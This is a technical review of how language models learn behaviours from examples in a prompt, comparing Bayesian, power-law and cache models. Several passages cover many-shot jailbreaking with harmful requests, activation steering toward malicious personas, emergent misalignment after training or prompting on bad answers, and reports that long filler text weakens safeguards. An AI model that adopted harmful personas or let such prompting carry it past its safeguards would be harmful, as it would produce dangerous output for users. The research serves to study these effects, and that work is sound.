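The efficiency s is the number of independent observations that one shot counts as. The predicted probability of an in-character answer is the average of p₁ and p₀, weighted by the current probabilities of the persona and the assistant.

Every shot adds s ln(p₁/p₀) to the log-odds of the persona. If p₁ is 0.98, p₀ is 0.3 and s is 1, that is about 1.2 per shot, and four shots raise the persona's probability from 1% to about 50%. If s is 0.064, the value fitted to one real model, the same increase takes about 61 shots. The probability of the answer itself levels off at p₁, so this law can have a ceiling below 100%.

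Arora and colleagues compared this Bayesian law with Anthropic's power law, the bounded version of that power law, which stays finite at zero shots, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of N. They first fitted all four to small transformers trained on artificial text from five random processes. The table gives errors averaged over model sizes. The error is how far a prediction typically misses, as a share of the average probability, so 0.03 means 3%. They fitted each law to the first part of the curve and tested it on the rest, except in the last column, where they fitted it to the whole curve.

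| Law | First 5% | First 10% | First 20% | First 50% | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0493 | 0.0439 | 0.0347 | 0.0295 | 0.0279 |
| Power | 0.0621 | 0.0415 | 0.0342 | 0.0288 | 0.0274 |
| Bounded power | 0.1138 | 0.0572 | 0.0356 | 0.0287 | 0.0272 |
| Logistic | 0.0814 | 0.0611 | 0.0354 | 0.0286 | 0.0268 |

The Bayesian law extrapolates best from the first 5% of the curve, but the power law does better from the first 10%, and the Bayesian law fits whole curves slightly worse than the other laws. Its advantage at 5% probably comes from its constraints. A version with more free parameters fitted whole curves better, with an error of 0.0269, but had an error of 0.1820 when it extrapolated from the first 5%.

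Some of the fitted parameters matched known properties of the artificial text. The five processes were equally common in training, and their fitted priors were roughly equal. Longer examples, which carry more information, had higher fitted efficiency.

### The same laws on real models

Arora and colleagues then tested seven instruction-trained models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. Three were personality questionnaires, for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The others covered common sense, logic and harmful requests. The researchers filled each model's context window with examples but left the last 10% out of the fits, because many models performed worse near the end of the window.

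The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the plain power law. The logistic curve's lead over the Bayesian law was statistically significant, but most of the other differences were not. The harmful requests largely determine these averages. For one small model, the error of each of the four laws was larger than the average probability being predicted.

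On the questionnaires, which give a cleaner comparison, the Bayesian law had the lowest error in only one of the 21 combinations of model and persona, the largest model on Machiavellianism. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had the highest error of the four for all three personas, at 0.015 to 0.024, compared with 0.011 to 0.017 for the bounded and logistic curves. Some of those two curves' advantage comes from having more free parameters. Still, the Bayesian law's assumption that each shot adds the same amount of evidence doesn't seem quite right.

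The fitted law can also suggest what later training changes. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction training lowers the prior for harmful behaviour without removing the ability to learn it from a prompt. Anthropic had found something similar, with a higher starting point and an unchanged slope. However, when Arora and colleagues fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, more than the prior changed:

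| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Efficiency, narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Efficiency, psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Ceiling p₁, personality questionnaires | 0.53–0.63 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Ceiling p₁, harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 |

These fits suggest that instruction training lowered the prior, but the evidence on the other parameters is unclear. The fitted values imply that training made each shot less informative, made the personas far easier to adopt fully and more than halved the ceiling for harmful answers. However, the parameters can compensate for each other. The rate of learning depends on both s and p₁/p₀, and p₀ is hard to estimate because no measurement shows it directly. The untrained model's answers also deteriorated in long prompts, which may have lowered its ceilings.

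The experiments with artificial text don't support the idea that training changes only the prior either. Training models to imitate one process soon shifted the prior towards it. Training on preferences, where the model learns to favour one text over another, also made the models worse at predicting every process, including the favoured one. All four laws fitted less well after preference training.

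### Evidence with diminishing returns

Bigelow and colleagues also treat a persona as a hypothesis, but they let each further shot add less evidence. With new letters for their constants, their formula is

log-odds = L₀ + g N^(1 − α) + h m

L₀ is the log-odds before any shots, g sets the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. With α = 0, the formula gives the ideal learner's straight line. The last term describes activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state as it runs. In this term, m is the strength of the steering and h is its effect per unit.

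The power of N comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which used the same expression for how evidence builds up over N training steps. Bigelow and colleagues replaced the steps with shots. They start from Anthropic's finding that the negative log-probability of each successive answer falls as a power law. Adding up n^(−α) from the first shot to the Nth gives roughly N^(1 − α)/(1 − α), whereas an ideal learner would accumulate N units. The ratio of the first quantity to the second is proportional to N^(−α), and they multiply the ideal learner's evidence by this factor.

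A memory that fades with distance leads to nearly the same formula. If a shot d places back adds log-evidence in proportion to d^(−β), the sum over N shots is the same as for a power-law cache. For β between 0 and 1 it grows roughly as N^(1 − β), so β takes the place of α. At β = 1 the log-odds rise with the logarithm of N, as they do in an urn model. The exponent Barenholtz measured in prose is close to 1, which makes a logarithmic curve less surprising, although that exponent doesn't describe the influence of shots.

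The two versions give the same totals but treat order differently. Bigelow and colleagues discount all N shots equally, regardless of position. If ten shots show a behaviour and ten show its absence, the evidence cancels in their formula, and the probability stays at its prior of 1% in either order. If influence instead fades with distance, with β = 0.7 and the evidence scaled so that ten consistent shots reach 50%, the probability is 15% when the behaviour comes last and 0.06% when it comes first. All the shots in the questionnaires were in character, so those results can't show which version is right.

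### Predicting the crossover

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five questionnaires. Three covered the same personality traits that Arora and colleagues tested, and two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The researchers averaged the probability of the in-character answer over 100 prompts for each combination of 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths. They fitted the resulting 725 values per questionnaire with four parameters.

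The formula's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. Correlations were about as high for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few shots. The correlation was 0.96 for the rotated sentiment labels that Agarwal and colleagues used, and 0.87 for harmless personas that the model was already inclined to adopt.

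The test held out whole steering strengths rather than shot counts, so every fit used results from all 25 shot counts at other strengths. The test shows that the formula can predict the effect of steering, but it provides little evidence about whether a curve fitted up to 32 shots would be right at 128.

Moderate steering worked like a change in the prior, adding a roughly constant amount to the log-odds whatever the number of shots. Strong steering broke this pattern, and the answers drifted towards chance even with long prompts. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini.

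The formula also gives the number of shots at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(L₀ + h m)/g]^(1/(1 − α))

In the example with an exponent of 0.3, N* is 10 without steering. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers it to about 4.4, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to about 19. A small change in steering can therefore make a large difference to how many examples it takes to change a model's behaviour. The predicted and measured crossovers correlated at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and at 0.91 in Qwen.

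### An urn on the same data

An urn might also achieve a correlation of 0.98. If a model followed the N^0.3 curve in the first table exactly, the urn in that table would still have a correlation of about 0.996 with it at the 25 shot counts that Bigelow and colleagues used. Any curve that rises at about the right place will have a high correlation. The error measure that Arora and colleagues used is much more sensitive. By that measure, the urn's error is 11% of the average probability, several times their errors for Llama 3.1 8B on the questionnaires. An urn with refitted pseudo-counts would do better, but nobody seems to have tried it.

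Anthropic's jailbreak percentages provide a partial test. Between 32 and 205 shots, an urn's log-odds can rise by at most ln(205/32), or 1.86, whatever its pseudo-counts. Claude 2.0's log-odds rose by 2.3 to 3.2, depending on the category of harm. Averaging over requests with different priors can't explain the larger rise, because it makes an urn's curve shallower. Sampling that favoured the most likely tokens could have steepened the measured curve. Otherwise, these results are evidence against a plain urn, and stronger evidence against any cache that has a fixed prior and gives older items less weight. Bigelow and colleagues' formula has no such limit on its slope.

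Negative log-probabilities favour the urn instead. When a behaviour is already likely, its negative log-probability is about e raised to minus the log-odds. For an urn, this falls in proportion to 1/N, a power law like those that Anthropic fitted to its questionnaires. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, it eventually falls faster than any power of N. Between 100 and 1,000 shots, it falls from 0.094 to 0.0099 for the urn, but from 0.010 to about 0.000001 for the N^0.3 curve. Their derivation thus starts from a power law but produces a curve that doesn't follow one. This conflict may not be visible at 128 shots, but it is a reason to distrust the formula at 1,000.

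Averaging can also produce diminishing returns that the individual curves don't have. Bigelow and colleagues found that their formula fits averages better than individual results. Suppose the log-odds for every question rise in a straight line from −4.6, and half the questions reach 50% probability after 5 shots and the other half after 100. The average probability is 50% at 10 shots and still only 55% at 50. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that evidence had almost stopped accumulating, even though the log-odds for every question were rising steadily, as they would for an ideal learner.

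Different behaviours may also follow different curves. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* trained small transformers to predict balls drawn from urns with eight kinds of ball in different proportions. Unlike a Pólya urn, these urns had fixed contents. After training on many different urns, the transformers predicted much as a Pólya urn with one pseudo-count per kind of ball would. After training on only a few, they predicted as if choosing between the urns they already knew. Transformers of the same design can therefore produce a logarithmic curve or a roughly linear one, depending on what they learned. A familiar persona might follow the roughly linear curve, and an arbitrary new habit the logarithmic one.

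### Short windows and long gains

These curves are hard to reconcile with the coin experiments. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the questionnaire experiments, Gupta and colleagues fitted a discount factor of 0.4655, which gives the whole history less weight than two fresh flips. With a fixed prior, all the shots after the first could raise the log-odds by at most 0.63, but going from 5% to 95% requires a rise of 5.9. Even the longest fitted window, about 11 flips for Mistral-7B-Instruct, allows a rise of only 2.4 after the first shot.

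One reply is that the prior also fades, as it does in Gupta and colleagues' formula. This removes the ceiling, but the model would then learn far too quickly. With the worked example's pseudo-counts and a γ of 0.4655, the probability passes 50% at the third shot and reaches 99.7% at the tenth. Delaying the 50% point to 50 shots would require a prior of nearly 10^17 imaginary observations. A fading prior can explain why a curve doesn't level off, but not why it takes dozens or hundreds of shots to improve.

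A better reply is that the coin's bias changed halfway through, while the questionnaires stayed the same. A model that forgets mainly when new evidence conflicts with old could have a short window on the coin and a very long one on a questionnaire, as Mistral-7B's behaviour on coins with a fixed bias suggested. If this is right, γ describes how a model responds to change and shouldn't be used to predict a many-shot curve.

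The last few shots might also carry information from earlier ones. By the time a model processes the hundredth answer, its internal state could summarise the previous 99, so attending to that one answer would bring in information from all of them. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this kind of relay by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written passage, then tracking how much the model's internal states still differed as the passage went on. Training suppressed the relay within about the first billion tokens, which makes this explanation less plausible. But the passages were unrelated to the prompts, and a relay may matter more when every answer follows the same pattern.

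The same measurements are evidence against a short exponential window in general. In the trained models, the difference faded roughly as a power of distance, with an exponent of about 0.55 to 0.7, over one or two thousand tokens. If the log-evidence from shots faded at that rate, the log-odds would grow as N^0.3 to N^0.45, which has the same form as Bigelow and colleagues' curve. This agreement could be a coincidence, because Xiang measured internal states and not the probability of any behaviour.

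The proposed cause of the fading also affects whether the order of the shots matters. If attention were spread evenly, each item's share would shrink as the text grew, regardless of its position, so all shots would be discounted equally, as Bigelow and colleagues assume. But completely even attention would correspond to α = 1, and the evidence would stop growing.

### Data that would separate the curves

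Longer runs of identical shots would help, but probabilities near 100% are hard to tell apart, and most of the curves get there. Two other measurements separate the predictors sooner. One is the effect of a single counterexample after 100 consistent shots. The other is the number of shots needed to reach 50% when steering lowers the log-odds by 3 throughout. With every predictor again set to start at 1% and cross 50% at about 10 shots, the results are:

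| Predictor | Fall in log-odds after one counterexample | Shots to reach 50% against steering |
|---|---|---|
| Cache with γ = 0.9, fixed prior | 0.2 | never |
| Pólya urn | 0.1 | 199 |
| N^0.3, all shots discounted equally | 0.2 | 54 |
| Log-evidence fading with distance, β = 0.7 | 2.3 | 31 |
| Cache with γ = 0.934, fading prior | 4.2 | 45 |
| Ideal choice between two hypotheses | 0.5 | 17 |

Neither measurement alone distinguishes all the predictors. A counterexample has nearly the same effect on the urn and the N^0.3 curve, but the effects of steering against the behaviour differ by a factor of nearly four. Steering has fairly similar effects on the two predictors with fading evidence, but a counterexample affects one almost twice as much as the other.

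Prompts that mix two patterns throughout would provide more information than a single counterexample. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words in which each word was a neighbour of the one before, either on a four-by-four grid or around a ring of 16 words. Stretches from the grid and the ring alternated in varying proportions. They fitted a modified version of Bigelow and colleagues' curve to the probability of a valid next word. The model took longer to learn the grid as the ring's share grew, and the fits implied a stronger prior against the grid than against the ring, which they attribute to the grid's greater complexity.

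A cache of word pairs might behave similarly. When the ring takes up more of the prompt, there are fewer examples from the grid to copy. The grid also has 24 links between words while the ring has 16, so it takes more text for all of the grid's links to appear. The evidence from inside the model is stronger. When the two patterns were equally common, the model's internal states represented both at once, in separate directions, whereas the researchers would expect simple copying to blend them. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the hidden structure operate in parallel. If so, a single curve may fit only because one process dominates in a particular prompt.

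A first comparison on questionnaires needs no new experiments. Bigelow and colleagues' 725 averages per questionnaire include steering against each persona, where the predictions of an urn model and their own formula differ most. Fitting both to the results for up to 32 shots and testing them on the rest would show which extrapolates better. The results for the 100 separate prompts behind each average would also show whether the diminishing returns are real or come from averaging.

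## Can repetition explain behaviour on questions never seen before?

A learning curve shows how quickly a model's behaviour changes, but not what the model has learned. If the right answer to a new question isn't the most common or most recent answer in the prompt, a predictor that only repeats words will make a different prediction from one that has inferred which character is speaking.

### A balanced answer key

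The persona questionnaires that Bigelow and colleagues used are full of such questions, because their answer keys are balanced between "yes" and "no". Suppose that a prompt for the persona interested in science contains these four questions, invented for illustration:

| Statement | In-character answer |
|---|---|
| I would love to own a telescope | Yes |
| Nature documentaries send me to sleep | No |
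| I read about new discoveries for fun | Yes |
| I never wonder how machines work | No |

The next two statements are "I would enjoy a tour of a laboratory" and "Chemistry lessons are a waste of time". The persona would say yes to the first and no to the second. A cache of answer words has counted two "yes" and two "no" answers, so it gives "yes" a probability of 50% for both statements. If the model already gave the two answers equal probability, the cache predicts no shift towards the persona, even with a longer prompt that has the same balance.

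For traits such as psychopathy, the models started well below 50% and got close to 100%. Here a cache does predict a shift, but only as far as 50%. For example, an urn with ten pseudo-counts and a 1% prior for the in-character answer gives that answer a probability of (0.1 + 64)/(10 + 128), or 46%, after 128 balanced shots.

Giving recent answers more weight doesn't help. If the last few answers happened to be "yes", the cache would raise the probability of "yes" on the next question, where it is right half the time. Over 100 randomly drawn prompts, these shifts would roughly cancel. A simple induction head has the same problem. It looks for what followed the current tokens earlier, but the same few tokens come before every answer, so it finds "yes" and "no" equally often.

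The five main questionnaires also produced different curves in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even though all had the same balanced key and a count of answer words would therefore be the same in each. Narcissism needed more shots than the other four to pass 50%, and weak steering affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism questions give the model a weaker signal of the persona.

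### Labels with swapped meanings

The same argument applies to sentiment tasks. If a prompt labels 16 favourable film reviews "negative" and 16 unfavourable ones "positive", each label occurs 16 times, so a plain cache adds the same amount to both and leaves the usual label ahead on a new review. A cache that favours recent labels could reduce the model's accuracy to chance, but neither cache can make the model choose the swapped label most of the time.

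*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) describes this test on six tasks with two labels each, scored against the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal examples to 22.5% with swapped ones, which means it followed the swapped labels 77.5% of the time. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, the lowest accuracy a label cache could produce.

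Instruction training doesn't seem to have made PaLM more like a cache, even though the instruction-trained versions didn't fall below chance either. Another experiment replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". A label cache would be at chance on this task too, but the instruction-trained models learned the labels better than the original models did. Instruction training seems to have strengthened both the ability to learn labels from examples and the habit of using words in their normal sense, and with 32 examples the habit had the stronger effect.

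More examples can overcome a model's tendency to use the usual sentiment labels, as they did when Agarwal and colleagues rotated those labels. Bigelow and colleagues used the same task and found that their instruction-trained model needed substantially more shots to adopt the rotated labels than to adopt a persona.

### Counting related words instead

The best defence of the classical models is that a cache needn't be limited to exact words. In 1992, Rosenfeld and Huang gave the example of a sentence in which a district attorney's office launches an investigation into loans made by several banks. A cache that counts only exact words can't predict "investigation" before it occurs, but a reader who has just seen "district attorney" might. Church's neighbours, the words that occur in similar news stories, become more likely in much the same way.

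Rosenfeld and Huang therefore made a list of trigger pairs. When the first word of a pair, A, occurs in a document, the second, B, becomes more likely from then on. They ranked the possible pairs by

U = P(B | A) × log(P(B | A) / P(B))

where P(B | A) is the frequency of B in documents that contain A, and P(B) is its overall frequency. The logarithm is the improvement in the prediction when B does come next, and the first factor is how often that happens. The ranking therefore favours pairs that are both strongly related and common enough to be useful. From 42 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, they kept about 620,000 of 400 million possible pairs.

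The resulting model reduced perplexity by 10% on other text from the newspaper and by up to 32% on a collection of mixed American prose. But as much as half of the reduction came from a separate component, an ordinary cache in which words triggered themselves. This was more than Rosenfeld and Huang had expected. They suggest that associations between different words weaken when the new text differs from the training text, while a word's tendency to repeat largely persists.

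Trigger pairs could handle the questionnaires if they linked answers to particular questions instead of words. "Yes" to the telescope question would trigger "yes" to the laboratory question and "no" to the complaint about chemistry lessons, so the balanced key would no longer matter. However, 1,000 questions with two answers each give nearly four million ordered pairs, and a classical system would have to learn the useful ones from text in which both answers occur.

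A neural cache, which compares the current context with earlier ones, doesn't need a list. Suppose the network's internal state after the laboratory statement is more similar to its states after the two statements that got a "yes" than to its states after the other two. If the similarity scores differ by 4, the cache gives "yes" a probability of 98%. But this prediction depends mostly on the network having already sorted the statements by whether a science enthusiast would agree with them.

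The published questionnaires can't rule out this kind of copying. When the prompt contains up to 128 statements about a single trait, a new statement probably has a close match among them. A harder test would leave out a whole subject, for example by filling the prompt with questions about astronomy and then asking about biology.

### When a count becomes a concept

The cache could also count in-character answers directly, whatever words they contain. An urn of this kind can make predictions for new questions. It also resembles a latent-concept model, because its predictions are the same as those of someone inferring the hidden bias of a coin. Bigelow and colleagues score each hypothesis by the number of answers in the prompt that contradict it. If every answer is in character, the evidence for the persona depends only on the number of shots, which is also what the urn counts. In that case,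 the two accounts use the same information but predict curves of different shapes.

Kuhn's cache only had to match words that had already appeared. A cache of in-character answers needs information about what a science enthusiast would say about laboratories before the subject comes up, and the latent-concept model relies mostly on this same information. The term "cache" then describes how the evidence adds up, but doesn't explain the transfer to new questions.

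An experiment could still distinguish inference about a character from a set of caches that each count one kind of opinion, because in inference, evidence for one hypothesis can lower the probability of another. If ten answers show a love of the night sky, they would suit an astronomer or an astrologer. If the eleventh dismisses horoscopes as nonsense, a model choosing between the two characters should expect fewer of an astrologer's other opinions, including opinions on subjects the prompt never mentioned. The caches would add one to the count for scepticism about horoscopes and leave the other counts unchanged. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted can't represent this competition either, since it includes only one persona and its absence.

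Improvements from prompts that contain no answers are also hard to explain with a cache, because a cache of earlier answers would be empty. Lampinen and colleagues describe an experiment in which introducing a translation as the work of a masterful translator improved the result more than a few plain examples did. They also cite evidence that a list of problems without solutions can substantially improve performance on similar problems, perhaps because the list cues a familiar kind of task.

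### Repeating the form of a sentence

Repeating a grammatical form falls somewhere between repeating a word and adopting a character. An English speaker can say "Maria sent the bank a letter" or "Maria sent a letter to the bank". After hearing one form, people are more likely to use it themselves, even to describe a different event, an effect psychologists call structural priming. *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production* (Mahowald, James and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 73 articles. Hearing a form multiplied the odds of using it by 1.67 on average when the two sentences had no words in common, and by 3.26 when they did. If a speaker were otherwise equally likely to use either form, hearing one would raise the chance of using it from 50% to 63% and 77%, respectively.

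Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models. They measured the probability of a sentence after each of two versions of an earlier sentence, which had the same content but different forms. For sentences like Maria's, the earlier and later sentences shared no words, not even "a" or "to", so a cache of words predicts no difference between the two versions. GPT-2 Large gave the later sentence a higher probability after the version with the same form in 65% of cases for the form with "to" and 72% for the other form, compared with 50% by chance.

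The effect also behaved like a cache in that it faded as more sentences separated the earlier sentence from the later one, and grew as the number of matching sentences rose from one to five. Some of the growth might come from the longer prompt, because the comparison was always with a single sentence of the other form. The effect also depended on meaning. It disappeared or reversed for two of the four forms tested when the earlier sentence was grammatical but meaningless.

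These are probabilities of sentences that the researchers supplied. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had seven models finish sentences such as "The student sent the" in their own words. Averaged over the models, the share of completions in each form was:

| Form of the completion | No earlier sentence | After the other form | After the same form |
|---|---|---|---|
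| "a letter to the bank" | 9% | 20% | 27% |
| "the bank a letter" | 3% | 4% | 9% |

An earlier sentence with neither form made almost no difference. Among completions that used one of the two forms, the form of the earlier sentence changed the odds by a factor of about 2.9. The factor for people is 1.67, though nobody has given people the same sentences.

An urn that counts sentence forms explains only part of this. If its pseudo-counts total A, a form's probability should be higher after the same form than after the other form by 1/(A + 1), and this difference should be the same for both forms. The measured differences are 7 percentage points for the form with "to" and 5 for the other. The larger problem is in the first row, where the share of the form with "to" more than doubled after the other form, from 9% with no earlier sentence to 20%. Under the urn, it should have fallen slightly.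 A cache would also need to count a broader class, perhaps any sentence in which someone transfers something to someone else.

The rarer form also roughly doubled between the last two columns, while the more common one rose by only about a third. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, propose testing whether models learn from their prediction errors by checking whether improbable examples influence them more. But an urn model shows the same effect, because adding one to a small count changes it by a larger proportion, so the effect can't distinguish error-driven learning from counting.

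These experiments still involve word repetition. The rarer form rose from 9% to 21% when the unfinished sentence reused a person from the earlier one, and completions that copied the form also tended to copy more of the words. These percentages come from an automatic classifier. In a smaller sample that the researchers labelled by hand, most of the differences from completions with no relevant earlier sentence were too small to be reliable.

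Sentences in different languages share few words. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (*Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, 2023) took eight experiments that psychologists had run on bilingual people, repeated them with language models, and found priming in most of them. For example, a passive sentence in Greek made an English passive more likely in all five models that had trained on Greek, but not in the two that hadn't. The results were weaker between German and English. Only one of the seven models showed a reliable effect from German to English, although the effect was in the expected direction in all seven.

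Structural priming shows that transformers adapt to patterns more abstract than words. Adapting to a sentence form is still very different from adopting a persona, because the form is visible in the text, whereas connecting telescopes with laboratories requires knowledge of the world.

### Bad examples that spread

Bad answers on one subject can also lead to bad answers on others. The best-documented cases involve fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o behaved badly on many kinds of questions after fine-tuning on wrong advice from a single field. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect was uneven in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), where a model fine-tuned on wrong career advice misbehaved most often on questions about safety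 and harm. Those questions were closer to its training examples than questions about its worldview or everyday relationships were.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so these results can't show what a prompt does. The closest evidence from prompts comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that a few kinds of bad example made one Gemini model misbehave on unrelated questions too. A cache of words can't explain this, but a cache that counts bad answers of any kind could, and so could a latent persona.

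Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning and prompting in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They put eight harmful answers to general questions in the prompts of four models, then tested the models on ordinary chat requests. Another model rated the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 100, and the average was 17. The average was 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 50 when the prompt told the models to be evil. Eight examples were therefore enough to affect replies on other subjects, but a plain instruction, which gives a cache model no examples to count, had a much larger effect.

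The fine-tuned models behaved worse on requests that were closer to the insecure code in the original model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between distance and harmfulness. For the models given eight examples in the prompt, the correlation was +0.43. This doesn't show whether the examples' influence fades on less similar questions, because distance was measured from the insecure code rather than from the examples. Measuring from the examples would be informative, because their influence should fall with distance if the model acts like a cache that compares contexts, but should fall little or not at all if it adopts a single persona that applies to everything.

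Some researchers have also reported that long stretches of unrelated text can weaken a model's safeguards. Neither account predicts this, because such text contains no examples of the behaviour and no evidence for a persona.

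## Does recency explain persona drift in long conversations?

Persona drift could have at least three causes. The opening instruction may lose influence because the conversation gets long, the chatbot may follow examples in the conversation, or it may return to the default character that training gave it, whatever the text contains. Recency explains the first two most naturally, because in both cases new text displaces old. It can explain a return to the default only through the static model.

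### What the classical models predict for a dialogue

Suppose a 100-token system prompt tells a chatbot to reply in French. Every later turn is also 100 tokens long, and the chatbot's partner speaks first. If the chatbot spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, the prompt would receive one half of it at the start of the first reply and one sixteenth at the start of the eighth.

A Pólya urn counts examples instead of tokens. If the instruction to reply in French counts as nine French examples and the habit of replying in English counts as one English example, the probability of French starts at 90%. If only the chatbot's own replies are then added to the urn, the average across conversations stays at 90%, but each conversation settles at its own level, which *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes as random and not inherent in the rule. In this example, about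 one conversation in eight would settle below 80% French and one in 500 below 50%, depending largely on the early replies.

If the partner writes only in English, each of the partner's turns adds to the urn's English count. The average probability of French therefore falls, eventually in proportion to one over the square root of the conversation's length.

Discounting older text can weaken a persona even when the conversation partner does nothing to change it. If the instruction and earlier replies lose a tenth of their weight with each new reply, while the trained habit keeps its full weight, the habit gradually comes to outweigh them.

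| Quantity | 1st reply | 8th reply | 100th reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's share of evenly spread attention | 50% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Probability of French: urn, own replies only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Probability of French: urn, partner writes English | 82% | 55% | 19% |
| Probability of French: γ = 0.9, fixed habit, own replies only | 90% | 84% | 36% |

Most of these quantities fall, so the fact that a persona fades is weak evidence about the cause. It is more useful to know how the chatbot ends up behaving, and whether equally long conversations with different content have the same effect.

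### Attention during self-chat

Li and colleagues' 2024 self-chat experiments, in which two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, are still the usual starting point, although they used models from 2023. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, each with a test question and an automatic way to score the reply, such as a program that detects French. To measure drift at a given round, they replaced the partner's message with the chatbot's test question and scored the new reply. They also substituted the partner's test question to see whether the chatbot had started following the partner's system prompt.

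An urn model that includes the partner's turns predicts that the chatbot will lose its own instruction and gradually adopt the partner's. But the researchers also tested a partner with no instruction and concluded that the partner's instruction did not cause the drift, so competing examples can't be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues also tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt. It stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. Attention spread evenly over all tokens wouldn't produce this pattern, because 100 tokens of the chatbot's own text would dilute the prompt as much as 100 tokens from the partner. In the example above, the share would fall from 50% to 33% during the first reply alone. Something about the partner's text seems to matter more than the number of tokens.

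The attention data come from one head of a 7-billion-parameter model over 12 conversations, while the main drift results come from a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers say they have shown only that the two effects occur together. They then replaced the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 6.25% becomes 25%. The chatbot followed its instructions better but scored somewhat lower on a test of general knowledge. So attention to the prompt affects how well a chatbot follows it, but this doesn't prove that falling attention caused the drift.

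### Meaningless text of the same length

The most direct test of length is to replace the conversation with filler. *ContextEcho* did this with long coding sessions that programmers donated. At chosen points, the software copied the session, told the model to set the coding task aside, asked it an unrelated question and discarded the copy, so the questions couldn't affect the original session. One question was "What's your favorite programming language?" A model in its default character typically replies that it has no preferences, while a drifted model might say Python and explain why. Another model scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

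The control was filler text with the same number of characters and the same turn structure. In the main session, which ran to 1,242 turns, replies after the real text scored at least 0.30 points lower than replies after filler for most of the 23 models. If attention were spread evenly, there would be no difference, because filler dilutes the opening as much as the session's code does. Length alone clearly can't explain the gap, although comparing two long texts would miss any effect that length had on both.

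Length also doesn't explain why equally long conversations have different effects. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich et al., 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, for more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The characters faded in both, but faster with ordinary requests. The longest dialogues, at 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, were well within the models' context windows, so the opening instruction was always available.

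### What the conversation contains

If content causes drift, its effect mostly did not accumulate in the coding sessions. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly. A discounted cache with a fixed prior levels off early, as these models did, whereas a plain urn model would have kept drifting slowly.

Two further results also resemble the behavior of a plain cache, which ignores order and doesn't need the text to be about the current task. The models shifted by a similar amount when a real session was shuffled or replaced with one from an unrelated project. All 23 models were also reading a session that Claude had written, so most of them were picking up another model's manner, much as a cache would. How each model drifts while writing its own session is still unknown.

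Drift after compaction, when the coding software replaces the earlier part of an overlong session with a summary, is harder to explain with a cache model. A cache of exact words should lose much of its contents, and the drift should shrink. Over 169 compactions, however, the average change was only −0.03 points. Perhaps the summary keeps enough of the style, or a few recent messages are enough to restore it.

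The size of the effect is uncertain. The main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points over the whole collection, but estimates from five judges from different model families differed even in sign, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The judges were more consistent about which models drift more. Simple features measured without a judge, such as hedging phrases and reply length, also changed. An extension in September 2026 found a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, so newer models haven't all become more stable.

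A chatbot's own replies are also part of a conversation's content. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked models a series of similar questions and checked whether a behaviour in one answer made it more likely in the next. Models were 57 to 59 percentage points more likely to refuse after a refusal than after an answer that complied. For invented facts, the difference was 12 to 13 points. The last answer had the most effect, and those two or three turns back had much less, as a steep discount on older content would predict.

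However, much of this persistence may have nothing to do with memory. Someone who asks two similar questions about weapons will probably get two refusals, even if the chatbot has no access to the first exchange. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbours were unrelated, the carryover largely disappeared. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent context, but the same thing would happen if the carryover came only from similar questions getting similar answers. A better test held the question fixed and varied only what came before it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their figures imply a difference of 17 points on one set of refusal questions and 5 on the other. The previous answer does seem to influence the next one, but by far less than the raw figures suggest.

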